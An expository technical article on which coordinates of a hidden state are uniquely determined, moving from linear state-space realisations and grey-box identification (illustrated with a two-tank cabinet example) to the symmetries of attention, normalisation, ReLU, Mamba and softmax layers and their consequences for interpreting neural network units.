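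Engineers use the balanced form to reduce the number of state variables in a model. *The Curious Case of In-Training Compression of State Space Models* (2025) does this to learned models by removing directions with small Hankel singular values. In the cabinet example, the true readings after one jug are 2, 1.4, 1.06 and 0.854. If we drop the second balanced variable, the remaining one-state model predicts 1.68, 1.42, 1.20 and 1.02. If we instead drop the fast variable from the modal form, the model predicts 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729, which is much less accurate at the start.

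| Rule | Variables for the cabinet | What the rule leaves open | When it runs into trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | Slow; fast | Order, sign and scale of each variable | Eigenvalues repeat or nearly repeat |
| Companion | 2.5 slow − 2.5 fast; 2.25 slow − 1.25 fast | Nothing, once everyone uses the same version | Several inputs and outputs; many states |
| Balanced | 0.93 slow + 0.36 fast; 0.93 fast − 0.36 slow | Sign of each variable | Hankel singular values repeat; the system is unstable |

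Each rule produces definite variables, but the three sets differ. De Schutter remarks that different properties stand out in different realisations, which is a good reason to use more than one form. It also means that calling a variable "canonical" is not evidence that the system contains a matching part.

### Where the rules break down

The modal form requires enough independent eigenvectors to serve as axes. Suppose two tanks are in series, each keeps 70% of its contents at each step, and the upper one drains partly into the lower one. Both eigenvalues are 0.7, but all the eigenvectors lie along one direction, so no coordinates give two independently decaying variables. Gilbert noted that a Jordan form, in which some variables feed others, must then replace the diagonal matrix.

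Suppose instead that two tanks each keep 90%, and each has its own inlet and dial. Then A is 0.9 times the identity matrix. Every T leaves A unchanged, so the modal rule selects no axes.

Eigenvalues that nearly repeat also cause practical trouble. If the lower tank in the series pumps 0.02% of its contents back up each minute, the eigenvalues separate slightly, to about 0.706 and 0.694, and the modal form exists again. But its two variables are proportional to the upper level plus or minus 0.03 times the lower level. These are nearly the same quantity, and a small error in A would change them greatly. DSPRelated's *Repeated Poles* notes that software has difficulty telling exactly repeated eigenvalues from close ones. MathWorks' *State-Space Realizations* describes the usual remedy of grouping clustered eigenvalues into a larger block. The variables inside that block are still not uniquely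 determined.

Even a simple oscillation needs a block of two variables, because its eigenvalues are a pair of complex numbers. Rotating the two axes within that block leaves A unchanged. An engineer can therefore identify the oscillation, but the modal form doesn't determine which combination of the two variables is its first coordinate.

The balanced form has the same weakness when Hankel singular values repeat. For example, a device that takes one input a minute and outputs it two minutes later must store the last two inputs, a and b. If those are its state variables, P and Q are both the identity matrix. Any rotation of the state variables preserves this, so the mixtures (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are as well balanced as a and b. *Scalable computation of input-normal/output-diagonal balanced realization for control-affine polynomial systems* (2024) reports a nonlinear example with six states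 in which two of the linearised system's Hankel singular values were 0.3536, and the method could not remove the remaining cross-terms.

In *On the balanced truncation error bound and sign parameters from arrowhead realizations*, Reiter, Embree and Gugercin (2020) prove that a stable, minimal continuous-time system never has repeated Hankel singular values if it has one input, one output, a symmetric A, and B equal to Cᵀ.

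With one input, the companion form leaves no such freedom, because A and B fix every axis. However, MathWorks advises against using it for computation where possible, because the controllability matrix used in the transformation is almost always close to singular for systems of moderate size. There are also several companion forms to choose from. In one of them, the state variables are the present reading and the reading a minute later if nobody pours.

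Hazewinkel's *On the nonexistence of continuous canonical forms for linear dynamical systems* (1975) showed that, with at least two inputs and two outputs, no continuous rule can assign unique coordinates to every minimal system. The problem arises even in a model with one state variable, where two inputs affect the state with weights cos θ and sin θ, and two outputs read it with the same weights. Turning θ gradually from 0 to 180 degrees reverses the sign of the input weights and the output weights. These reversals cancel, so the input-output behaviour is the same at both angles. A continuous rule would therefore have to assign the same coordinate at both, but following the coordinate continuously from 0 to 180 degrees reverses its sign. Any rule must flip the sign somewhere in between, which gives opposite coordinates to two almost identical systems.

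### Conventions and anchors

These rules are conventions that select coordinates for convenience, using only the behaviour, so they work the same way whatever is inside the cabinet. If the cabinet contains the second engineer's front and back tanks, the modal form still returns a slow and a fast variable. The modal form is still valid, but "slow tank" would be a poor name for the slow variable.

An anchor is a claim that ties coordinates to something outside the model, such as "no pipe joins the tanks" or "this sensor measures the level in the back tank". Because it is a claim, an anchor can be false, unlike a convention, which can only be inconvenient.

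Fixing the coordinates by convention can still make a model easier to estimate. Bryutkin and colleagues estimate linear systems with Bayesian methods, which give a probability distribution over models instead of a single best one. When every entry of A, B and C is free, equivalent models spread the distribution over many peaks and ridges, which makes it hard to explore computationally. The companion form removes this redundancy. Bryutkin and colleagues prove that, with matching prior assumptions, the free and companion forms give the same distribution for any invariant, such as an eigenvalue.

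To learn about physical parts, engineers use grey-box identification. A black-box model leaves every matrix entry free, while a grey-box model fixes some entries, or relations between entries, from known physics. Mercère, Prot and Ramos (2014), in *Identification of parameterized gray-box state-space systems*, begin with a black-box fit, whose matrices we can call A₀, B₀ and C₀. They then look for a T and a list of physical parameters θ such that

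A₀T = TA(θ), B₀ = TB(θ), C₀T = C(θ).

The matrices on the right have the structure that physics requires. Finding T identifies which mixtures of the anonymous variables are the physical ones. *Blind Identification of State-Space Models in Physical Coordinates* (2021) solves such equations for mechanical systems, whose matrices have a known arrangement of mass, stiffness and damping terms.

*Identification of Structured LTI MIMO State-Space Models* (2015) observes that a grey-box model usually has fewer parameters than a black-box one but is harder to fit reliably. If the engineer fits the black-box model first, the remaining equations couple the physical parameters with T, and the estimate of T can be very sensitive to errors.

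An anchor that assumes the wrong physical structure can also produce wrong parameter values. *Systematic Gray-Box Identification Methodology for Voltage Source Converters* (2026) tries to recover physical parameters from the locked models that manufacturers supply for power converters, devices that link direct-current equipment to the electricity grid. When the assumed structure matched the hidden one, the method recovered the original control settings, and the two frequency responses differed by less than 1%. When the assumed model lacked some physical elements, the fit compensated with physically unrealistic control settings. Implausible values can alert an engineer to a bad anchor, but a wrong structure may also fit with plausible values, as the cabinet example shows.

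### When only T = I is left

To check whether the known entries fix the coordinates uniquely, an engineer takes a minimal model with those entries, applies an unknown transformation T, and works out which choices of T preserve them. The coordinates are unique if the only such choice is the identity, T = I.

Suppose a drawing of the first design shows two unconnected tanks and a dial that reads their total. Then A must be diagonal and C must be (1, 1). Because the eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5 differ, only scaling and swapping the coordinates keep A diagonal, and keeping C at (1, 1) requires every scaling factor to be 1. The tanks can still be swapped, but listing the slower one first fixes their order and leaves only T = I.

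A drawing of the second design shows that all the water enters the front tank and that the dial reads only that tank. So the second entry of B must be 0 and C must be (1, 0), which means T must be diagonal with entries 1 and s, where s can be any number except 0. An engineer can still rescale the back level, which changes the flow rates to 0.2s from front to back and 0.2/s from back to front. If the engineer also knows that each tank loses exactly 10% to the outside, the front tank must pass 20% to the back tank, so s = 1.

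Counting fixed entries cannot replace this test. T has four entries, but fixing all four entries of A at the first engineer's values still leaves both variables free to change scale, because two of those values are just the eigenvalues, which were already known from the readings.

The drawings contradict each other, yet all of them pass the test and fit the readings equally well. The test can show that a structure allows only one set of tank levels, but not that the structure is correct.

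The test also relies on minimality. *Quantum Hamiltonian Identifiability via a Similarity Transformation Approach and Beyond* (2018) shows that for non-minimal systems, passing the test is necessary but not sufficient for identifiability. As with the spare third tank, there may be other models with the same input-output behaviour that no T connects.

### Sensors inside the system

A sensor on an internal variable fixes the choice of coordinates more firmly than a drawing does, because it adds new evidence. Suppose the engineers put a float in one tank and pour a jug into the empty cabinet. One float reading is then enough to distinguish the two designs, which no number of dial readings could do. In the first design, the float starts at 1 litre whichever tank it is in. In the second, it starts at 2 litres in the front tank or at zero in the back tank.

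The second engineer already measures one of the two state variables with the dial on the front tank. More generally, Leung and Warnick show in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on State Transformations that Preserve the Causal Structure* that if the outputs are some of the state variables themselves, then T must have the block form [[I, 0], [T₃, T₄]]. The measured variables therefore keep their meaning, but each hidden variable can still become a mixture of hidden variables (through T₄) and measured ones (through T₃).

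If sensors measure every state variable, T must be the identity matrix I. Taghavian and Sjölund likewise found that holding the states fixed leaves no non-trivial freedom in the matrices. But for A to be unique, the inputs must also move the state in every direction. In *Computing Different Realizations of Linear Dynamical Systems with Embedding Eigenvalue Assignment*, Szlobodnyik and Szederkényi (2022) show that several versions of A may fit even when B and C are known and every state is measurable.

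For example, suppose an inlet fills two tanks equally, and a float measures the level in each. Both levels then fall by 10% a minute and stay equal. Each tank might keep 90% of its water each minute, or it might keep 70% and pass 20% to the other tank through a pipe. The floats fix the meaning of both variables, but the engineer still can't tell whether a pipe connects the tanks. Pouring a jug of water into only one tank would reveal this.

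Szlobodnyik and Szederkényi prove that the possible matrices form a convex set, so any blend of two solutions is also a solution. In this example, each tank could keep 80% and pass on 10%. When flows between tanks can't be negative, blending two networks keeps every link that either contains. The densest possible network therefore contains every link found in any of the others, so a link missing from it is missing from them all. This sometimes lets an engineer prove that two parts are unconnected without knowing how the rest fit together.

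### Which changes preserve a causal network

Engineers may not need names for hidden variables if they only want to know how the measured ones affect each other. In a row of three tanks, for example, the inlet feeds the upper tank, which keeps 80% of its water and passes 20% to the middle tank. The middle tank keeps half and passes half to the lower tank, which keeps 80%. Floats measure the water level in the upper and lower tanks, but the middle tank's level is hidden.

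Measuring the hidden level in gallons changes nothing important, but replacing it with a new variable k, equal to the middle level plus the upper level, changes the causal diagram. The lower level at the next minute becomes 0.8 times the lower level, plus 0.5k, minus 0.5 times the upper level. Pouring water into the upper tank now also raises k directly. The diagram therefore has a path from the inlet to the lower tank that bypasses the upper tank, and a negative link from the upper tank to the lower one. Both floats still give the same readings.

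Leung and Warnick give the exact condition for avoiding this. Let A₁₂ contain the effects of hidden variables on measured ones, and let A₂₂ contain the effects of hidden variables on each other. A transformation preserves the measured variables' influences on each other and on themselves, along with the inputs' influences on them, if and only if

A₁₂A₂₂ⁱT₄⁻¹T₃ = 0 for every i ≥ 0.

Any amount of a measured variable that T₃ adds to the hidden variables must never affect a measured variable. Setting T₃ to zero always satisfies this condition, and T₄ can then be any invertible matrix. So the hidden coordinates remain arbitrary even if an engineer knows the complete network of measured variables.

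Input-output behaviour doesn't determine that network either. Woodbury and Warnick, in *Abstractions and Realizations of Dynamic Networks*, calculate that reconstructing it from p measured signals requires p² − p prior facts about its structure, such as the absence of a particular link. The three-tank system has two measured signals, so it needs two such facts. It suffices to know that the lower tank never affects the upper one and that the inlet affects the lower tank only through the upper one. The link from the upper tank to the lower is then the transfer function from the inlet to the lower tank divided by the one from the inlet to the upper tank.

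With ten measured signals, the engineer needs 90 facts. Woodbury and Warnick also describe intermediate models that split the signals into groups and represent only the links within each group. With two groups of five, the engineer needs 40 facts, but the model does not specify the direct links between the groups.

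## Which axes a trained network's own structure singles out

Kalman's theorem leaves the realisation open because the engineers can only record a dial's readings. An interpretability researcher can read every weight and activation in a trained network and so already has the realisation, which may seem to make the comparison with the cabinet fail.

### What reading the weights settles

Reading the weights shows which realisation a network uses, but not whether its coordinates mean anything. Suppose the cabinet contains a computer that simulates two tanks, and we can read its program. If the program stores the front and back levels, we can overwrite the stored back level and watch the dial, and the existence of other realisations doesn't affect the result. But the programmer could have stored the slow and fast levels instead and produced the same dial readings. In a trained network, the corresponding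 choice depends on the random starting weights and the optimiser.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, accept that the geometry of one trained network is a fact about that network. But they argue that if a change to the weights alters a property but not the network's function, the property belongs to those particular weights and the procedure that produced them. A researcher who wants to generalise must show that the property is stable across random seeds and training runs.

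So the ambiguity affects a general claim such as "networks trained on these photographs have a truck unit", but not a claim about one network, such as "setting unit 12 to zero makes this network misclassify trucks", which anyone can test on that network.

Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, points out that coordinate 17 in one saved model can be minus coordinate 203 in another that computes the same function. Sweeney reports that, in two families of language models, models fine-tuned from the same base kept 96.2% to 100% of their coordinates in place. Between models from separate pretraining runs, only 0.5% to 3.1% of coordinates had matches that stayed stable across sets of prompts. A coordinate's name can therefore still apply after fine-tuning, but a researcher shouldn't expect it to apply to another model trained from scratch.

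### Symmetries, component by component

A symmetry of a network is a change to its weights that leaves its output the same for every input. Networks contain several kinds of hidden vector, and the symmetries of each depend on the neighbouring operations.

| Hidden vector | Changes of coordinates that preserve the function | What singles out axes |
|---|---|---|
| Between two linear layers | Any invertible matrix | Nothing |
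| Queries and keys in attention | Any invertible matrix; with rotary position encoding, a rotation and scaling of each pair of coordinates | Nothing; rotary encoding singles out planes |
| Values in attention | Any invertible matrix | Nothing |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Orthogonal transformations, or only signed permutations if the gains stay separate | The gains |
| ReLU layer | Reordering and positive scaling | The nonlinearity |
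| State in a Mamba layer | Reordering and scaling | Unequal decay rates |

If one linear layer directly follows another, multiplying the vector between them by any invertible matrix D need not change the output, because the second layer can cancel D. Cain's test on handwritten digits is an example.

Attention has the same freedom, though less obviously. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, represents a text with one vector for each token (a word or part of a word). Each attention head computes a query q and a key k for every token, and the score qᵀk determines how much one token draws on another. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix M and every key by M⁻ᵀ, the inverse transpose of M, leaves the score unchanged, because qᵀMᵀM⁻ᵀk = qᵀk. If queries have 128 coordinates, M has 16,384 entries, which can take any values that keep M invertible.

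Many current models also use rotary position encoding, which restricts M. It rotates each pair of coordinates in the query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different rate for each pair. The score becomes qᵀRk, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens. Because R stands between Mᵀ and M⁻ᵀ, they cancel only if they commute with every such rotation. Only matrices that rotate and scale each pair separately do, which reduces the free numbers in M from 16,384 to 128.

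In *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) prove that this list is complete for almost all weights. An attention layer's only other symmetries are reordering the heads and transforming the values, the vectors that carry information from one token to another. No position-dependent rotation separates the value weights from the output weights, so any invertible matrix can be applied to the former and undone in the latter.

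Even the restricted freedom makes angles between keys unreliable. For example, the keys (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, where the two numbers in each key come from different rotary pairs and every other coordinate is zero. Dividing the second pair by 10 in every key and multiplying it by 10 in every query changes no scores, but it raises the cosine similarity of these two keys from 0 to 0.98.

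Yao and colleagues apply this to KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarities. Two networks that compute the same function could therefore discard different tokens. They suggest measuring how far two keys differ by the squared change in score when one replaces the other, averaged over the queries the network produces. That average is the same for every choice of M.

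#### The residual stream

The residual stream is the running vector for each token, which every layer reads from and adds to. Before a layer reads it, a common operation called RMSNorm divides it by its root-mean-square size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, its gain. A rotation doesn't change a vector's size. *ARO* (2026) explains that without gains, we can therefore rotate the whole stream without changing the network's output, if we also adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it.

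Gains interfere with these rotations by stretching particular axes. But *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the next layer's weight matrix can absorb the gains, which restores the freedom to rotate. Sweeney studies models as their developers store them, with the gains separate. If no two coordinates share the same gains at every normalisation, the only orthogonal transformations still allowed are signed permutations. Sweeney checked five public models and found no two coordinates with the same gains at every normalisation.

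LayerNorm, an alternative to RMSNorm, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. The only remaining symmetries are reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs together. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) restores the rotational symmetry of RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring linear layers.

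Whether the residual stream has a privileged basis depends on whether we consider only the function the network computes or also how it was trained. The normalisation gains do not single out a basis for the function, because they can be absorbed into the adjacent weights without changing any output. However, training treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions, because it adjusts one gain per coordinate, and common optimisers such as AdamW also adapt their steps weight by weight. This is a reason to look for meaning along these axes, but a weaker one than the nonlinearity in a ReLU layer provides.

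Anyone who moves results between models has to match the order and signs of the receiving model's coordinates. Sweeney reordered the coordinates of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B and flipped some of their signs, which left the model's function unchanged. He then transferred a small add-on that the original model used to classify the sentiment of film reviews. With the same reordering and sign flips applied to the add-on, accuracy was 0.944, compared with 0.945 before the transfer. With only the reordering applied, accuracy was 0.523, about the same as with no add-on.

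#### ReLU and Mamba layers

A ReLU layer sets negative coordinates to zero and keeps the rest unchanged. Multiplying a unit's input by any positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so dividing its outgoing weights by that factor preserves the network's function. Reordering the units also preserves it if the outgoing weights are reordered to match. The outgoing weights can't generally undo a rotation, because ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which searches for rotations that make language models easier to compress, reports that the weights can't fully absorb a rotation at the activation function.

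Mamba is a family of state-space models used for text. *An Exact Instrument for State Usage in Selective State-Space Models* (2026) writes the first version's update for one coordinate of the state as

xᵢ(t) = āᵢ(t)xᵢ(t−1) + Δ(t)Bᵢ(t)u(t),

where āᵢ is the fraction that the coordinate retains and Δ is a step size. The layer computes Δ, B and the readout weights C from the current token. Because A is diagonal, *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models* (2026) can treat every coordinate as a separate recurrence of one number.

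In this equation, multiplying xᵢ and Bᵢ by any nonzero number s and dividing Cᵢ by s leaves the output unchanged, as does reordering the coordinates. Because many channels share the same B and C, both changes must be the same in every channel. Mixing two coordinates with different decay rates would destroy the diagonal form. Mamba's architecture in effect has the modal form built in, so it shares that form's weakness of not singling out individual axes when decay rates coincide.

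According to *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026), Mamba-2 gives all the state coordinates within a head the same decay rate. Its recurrence alone would therefore allow any invertible matrix to mix them, as long as the operations that compute B and C could change to match. Mamba-3 adds a rotation to each pair of coordinates, so its recurrence allows a rotation and scaling of each pair, as rotary attention does. Small design changes can therefore determine whether a state coordinate has its own axis.

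### Why a nonlinearity blocks rotation

In the early 1990s, Albertini and Sontag, in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, asked Kalman's question about recurrent networks. A discrete-time version of their network is

x(t+1) = σ(Ax(t) + Bu(t)), y(t) = Cx(t),

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as tanh, applied to each coordinate separately. If σ(z) = z, this is a linear state-space model, and any invertible T gives another realisation. Albertini and Sontag proved that for a suitable nonlinear σ and almost all weights, two such networks have the same input-output behaviour only if a signed permutation connects them. If σ isn't odd, meaning that σ(−z) and −σ(z) differ, even the sign changes disappear.

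They note that the general theory of nonlinear realisation guarantees only that some smooth invertible map relates two networks' states. A nonlinear model is therefore more ambiguous than a linear one when the form of its equations is unrestricted, but it can be far less ambiguous when that form is fixed. With 64 state variables, the family of equivalent linear models has 4,096 continuous dimensions, while the nonlinear network has only a finite set of alternatives, which differ only in the order and signs of their units.

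We can see why with two units and σ = tanh. Suppose their inputs are (2, 0), so their outputs are (0.96, 0). If we rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 1.41) and the outputs become (0.89, 0.89). Rotating the original outputs instead gives (0.68, 0.68). Because the results differ, undoing the rotation in the next weight matrix would not restore the network's function. Swapping the two units, or flipping the sign of one, gives the same result whether we do it before or after applying σ. The rotation would also give the same result either way if σ(z) = z.

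This shows that rotating the state fails, but the theorem also has to exclude every other way of matching the behaviour. The simplest case is one unit with input weight b and output weight c. If the unit is linear, the observer sees cbu, so b = 1 and c = 2 can't be told apart from b = 2 and c = 1. Larger inputs don't help, just as pouring twice as much water in the cabinet example only doubles the readings. With tanh, the observer sees c·tanh(bu). An input of 0.01 gives about 0.02 in both cases, but an input of 3 gives 1.99 in the first and 1.00 in the second. Since tanh(z) = z − z³/3 + …, matching the responses to inputs of every size requires both cb and cb³ to match. If they aren't zero, b² must also match, which leaves only the sign of b free.

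When there is a second unit, the theorem requires the two input weights to differ in size. If they do, the curves tanh(b₁u) and tanh(b₂u) have different shapes, and the observer can separate their contributions. If both weights equal b, the first response is (c₁ + c₂)tanh(bu), from which the observer can learn only the sum of c₁ and c₂.

Albertini and Sontag, in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*, give the full conditions for networks that start from rest:

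- σ is smooth and odd, has infinitely many nonzero derivatives at zero, and flattens out for large inputs. The function tanh qualifies.
- Every unit receives some external input directly, and no two units have the same input weights up to sign.
- Every unit feeds at least one output directly.
- The linear system with the same A and B is controllable.

The weights that break the last three conditions are solutions of polynomial equations, so weights drawn at random satisfy them with probability 1. Trained networks are less certain to satisfy them, because pruning sets many weights to exactly zero and most units in a deep network receive no external input directly. In *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, Albertini and Sontag allow any starting state and replace the output condition with observability, so a unit may influence the output through other units. They also show that observability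 is necessary, because if two starting states produce the same outputs for every input, we can't tell from the network's behaviour which one it started in.

The theorem relates networks of the stated form only to each other. If two engineers trained tanh networks that reproduced a cabinet's behaviour exactly, their units would be the same except for order and sign, but the proof doesn't show that any unit corresponds to a tank. The axes are reproducible because both engineers chose the same nonlinearity, and the cabinet may contain nothing like it.

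### Hidden symmetries in ReLU networks

ReLU is not one of the functions that Albertini and Sontag's theorems cover, because it has a corner at zero. It also satisfies an identity that causes trouble: ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) uses it to construct two networks with three hidden units each and the same function:

ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ReLU(−x₁ − 1) + ReLU(−x₂ − 1) − 6,

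ReLU(2 − x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) − 10.

The first unit of the first network is active when x₁ + x₂ is above 2, while its counterpart in the second network is active when x₁ + x₂ is below 2, so a researcher would give them opposite names. No reordering or positive scaling of the units turns one network into the other.

This example depends on an exact cancellation among the weights. In networks with one hidden layer and unrestricted inputs, almost all weights allow only reordering and scaling of the hidden units. But *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar) shows that depth makes such reversals possible without any coincidence among the weights. A later layer receives the outputs of earlier ReLUs, which are never negative. One of its units can therefore always be on and act linearly, which lets it compensate when another unit reverses.

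For example, suppose a layer takes a non-negative input a and outputs ReLU(a − 1) + 2·ReLU(a). The second unit is active for every positive a. The same function can be written as ReLU(1 − a) + 3·ReLU(a) − 1. This replaces a unit that is active above 1 with one that is active below 1, and compensates by changing the second unit's outgoing weight from 2 to 3 and adding a constant of −1.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues also describe hidden boundaries. Each first-layer unit has a boundary in the input space where it switches on. If every second-layer unit is off all along that boundary, the output doesn't bend there, and the boundary may be able to move without changing the function. They construct networks in which each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole network isn't, so checking layers in pairs can miss a symmetry.

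Spare units, like the spare states in a non-minimal realisation, don't always explain why these networks have extra symmetries. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) shows that there are open sets of weights where no smaller version of the network could compute the same function, yet continuous symmetries remain beyond reordering and scaling. Minimality therefore doesn't guarantee that reordering and scaling are the only possible changes to a deep ReLU network, whereas Kalman's theorem gives every possible change to a minimal linear system.

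The same paper also shows that if the input and every hidden layer have at least two units, some open set of weights is identifiable up to reordering and positive scaling. Open sets have positive volume, so identifiable and non-identifiable weights can both arise without fine-tuning. The theorems don't establish how often training produces each, so someone who wants to name a unit in a particular network would have to check whether that network's weights are identifiable.

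### The last layer of a language model

No elementwise nonlinearity follows the last hidden vector of a language model. The model has a vector g(y) for each token y in its vocabulary, and it computes the probability that y comes next after a text x as

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where f(x) is the last hidden vector and the sum runs over all tokens y′. This formula is called a softmax. Roeder and co-authors showed in 2021 that, for a broad class of models of this kind, the probabilities determine f up to an invertible matrix.

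To derive the result, choose a reference token y₀ and subtract its log probability, which removes the sum:

log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives identical probabilities for every text. If the hidden vectors have n coordinates, pick n tokens for which the differences g(y) − g(y₀) are linearly independent, and make these differences the rows of a matrix L. Let L′ contain the corresponding rows for the second model. Then Lf(x) = L′f′(x), so

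f(x) = L⁻¹L′f′(x)

for every x. The matrix L⁻¹L′ is the same for all texts, and it is invertible as long as the vectors f(x) span all n dimensions. This is close to the proof of Kalman's theorem, with differences in log probability in the place of future outputs.

In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues call the requirement on spanning directions "diversity". They expect it to hold in language models such as GPT-2, which has about 50,000 tokens but only hundreds or thousands of coordinates. It can fail in image classifiers, which often have fewer classes than coordinates. When it holds, a linear probe on the last layer of one model carries over to any other model with equal probabilities, after a matching change to the probe's weights, but the models' individual units need not match. Nielsen and colleagues describe the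 identifiability of intermediate layers as an open problem.

Equal probabilities are also an idealisation, because two training runs never match exactly. In 2025, Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee that a linear map relates two models' hidden vectors. In their construction, one classifier gathers the hidden vectors for each class into a cluster near that class's vector g(y). A second classifier has the same clusters, arranged so that no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Lengthening all the class vectors while keeping the hidden vectors fixed makes both classifiers more confident in the same answers. Their probabilities therefore converge, but the clusters don't move, so there is still no linear map between them.

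In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the hidden vectors never rose above 0.001, although it would be 1 if an invertible matrix related them. This happens because a confident classifier assigns almost no probability to wrong answers. When it classifies a truck, the divergence barely changes whether it assigns "car" a thousand or a million times the probability of "horse", but the proof relies on these ratios.

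Two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, also arranged their classes differently. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one network, and between the cars and the horses in the other. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and the mean canonical correlation was 0.55. This illustrates the mechanism better than it confirms the theorem, because the divergence between the networks was about 1.1, which isn't close to zero. The networks also had only two coordinates for ten classes, so the clusters had to form a ring. On a synthetic task, wider networks learned more similar representations.

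Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance, which compares how log-probability differences vary across inputs and labels, including unlikely labels. Two models that are close enough by this distance must have similar representations. The CIFAR-10 networks were too far apart for the guarantee to apply.

Experiments on whole transformers suggest that separate training runs differ by more than the known symmetries. If symmetries were the only difference, reversing them would make two networks identical, and averaging their weights would not hurt performance. Tran and colleagues aligned networks by reversing these symmetries, then measured performance at points on the straight line between their weights. When they had retrained only the first attention layer of small models, alignment cut the drop in performance along the line to about a tenth of what it was without alignment. When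 they retrained entire models on large data sets, such as ImageNet, they found no line without a large drop. They caution that nobody can yet prove that an alignment is the best available, so a better method might still find a match.

### Cosine similarity depends on the coordinates

After the test on handwritten digits, Cain varied how strongly the change of coordinates distorts the space. He measures the distortion by κ, the ratio of the matrix D's largest stretch factor to its smallest. When κ is 1, D is a rotation, perhaps with a uniform scaling, and every cosine similarity stays the same. When κ was 20, 37% of the images in his CIFAR-10 test had a different nearest neighbour, although the network's predictions did not change.

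Small changes in angle can change which neighbours are nearest. In Cain's main CIFAR-10 test, cosine similarities changed by only 0.05 on average, less than half as much as for the digits, but the lists of neighbours overlapped by almost the same amount. Many images have several neighbours at nearly equal angles, so a slight distortion reorders them.

These experiments don't show how much two trained networks would differ. Cain inserts D after a hidden layer and cancels it in the classifier. If the hidden layer ends in a ReLU, retraining the same architecture could rarely produce such a layer, because D usually makes some outputs negative and a ReLU can't output negative values. The scalings that a ReLU layer allows can still change angles a lot. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0) have a cosine similarity of 0.71, which falls to 0.10 if we multiply the second unit by 10.

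Whether cosine similarity is reliable therefore depends on where in the network we measure it. The residual stream's exact symmetries preserve angles if we treat the gains the same way throughout, but those of queries, keys, values and ReLU layers do not.

Cain suggests whitening as a standard choice of coordinates, which rescales the hidden vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. In the digits network, the variances along different directions ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, and whitening made them all 1. If an invertible matrix connects two representations of the same data, their whitened versions differ only by an orthogonal transformation, so their cosine similarities agree. But whitening is a convention, like the balanced form, and it may not suit the question because it gives a direction with almost no variation as much weight as the most variable one.

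Another option is to use a quantity that needs no convention. Researchers often compare the weights w of a linear probe with a steering vector v, which they add to a hidden vector to change a model's behaviour. A change of coordinates turns v into Dv and w into wD⁻¹, which can change the angle between them but not their product wv, because D⁻¹ and D cancel. This product is the amount by which adding v raises the probe's reading.

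### Why a privileged axis may carry several concepts

An axis that the architecture singles out can be unique and still mix several variables. Suppose a tanh network receives the position c of a cup and the position k of a knife, and one unit has an input weight of 1 for each. After one step from rest, the unit holds tanh(c + k), which represents neither object on its own. If the network meets Albertini and Sontag's conditions, any network of the same form with the same behaviour must still contain this unit, up to its sign.

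The task itself might depend on c + k, which would give the unit a natural name. A network may also mix concepts because it has too few units. Cain writes a hidden vector as h ≈ Fa, where each column of F is the direction for one concept and a lists how active each concept is. In superposition, F has more columns than h has coordinates, so the concepts can't all have perpendicular directions, let alone a unit each.

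For example, a layer with two ReLU units might represent a cup by the direction (1, 0), a knife by (0, 1) and a plate by (0.7, 0.7). The first unit then responds to both cups and plates. If only one object appears at a time, the two units together still distinguish all three. A faint cup and a faint knife, each with strength 0.7, would produce the same vector as a plate, but this causes few errors if the combination is rare. Reordering and rescaling the units doesn't separate the cup from the plate, and a name for "plate" has to refer to a direction between the axes.

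## Latent units in autoencoders

A ReLU or tanh layer has definite axes because its nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Most autoencoders apply no such nonlinearity to the latent units that researchers want to name. If those units have definite axes, the axes must come from something else, such as a penalty on the weights, an assumed distribution for the latent variables, or a restriction on the decoder.

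### Linear autoencoders and factor rotation

A linear autoencoder encodes data x as z = W₁x and rebuilds it as W₂z. Training minimises the squared difference between x and W₂W₁x. If we insert an invertible matrix T after the encoder and T⁻¹ before the decoder, the product (W₂T⁻¹)(TW₁) is still W₂W₁. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin, Bloom and colleagues, 2019) explains that training therefore finds only the principal subspace, which is spanned by the directions in which the data vary most. Within that subspace, the latent units can be any set of axes. The same freedom appears when Ho and Kalman's method factors the Hankel matrix.

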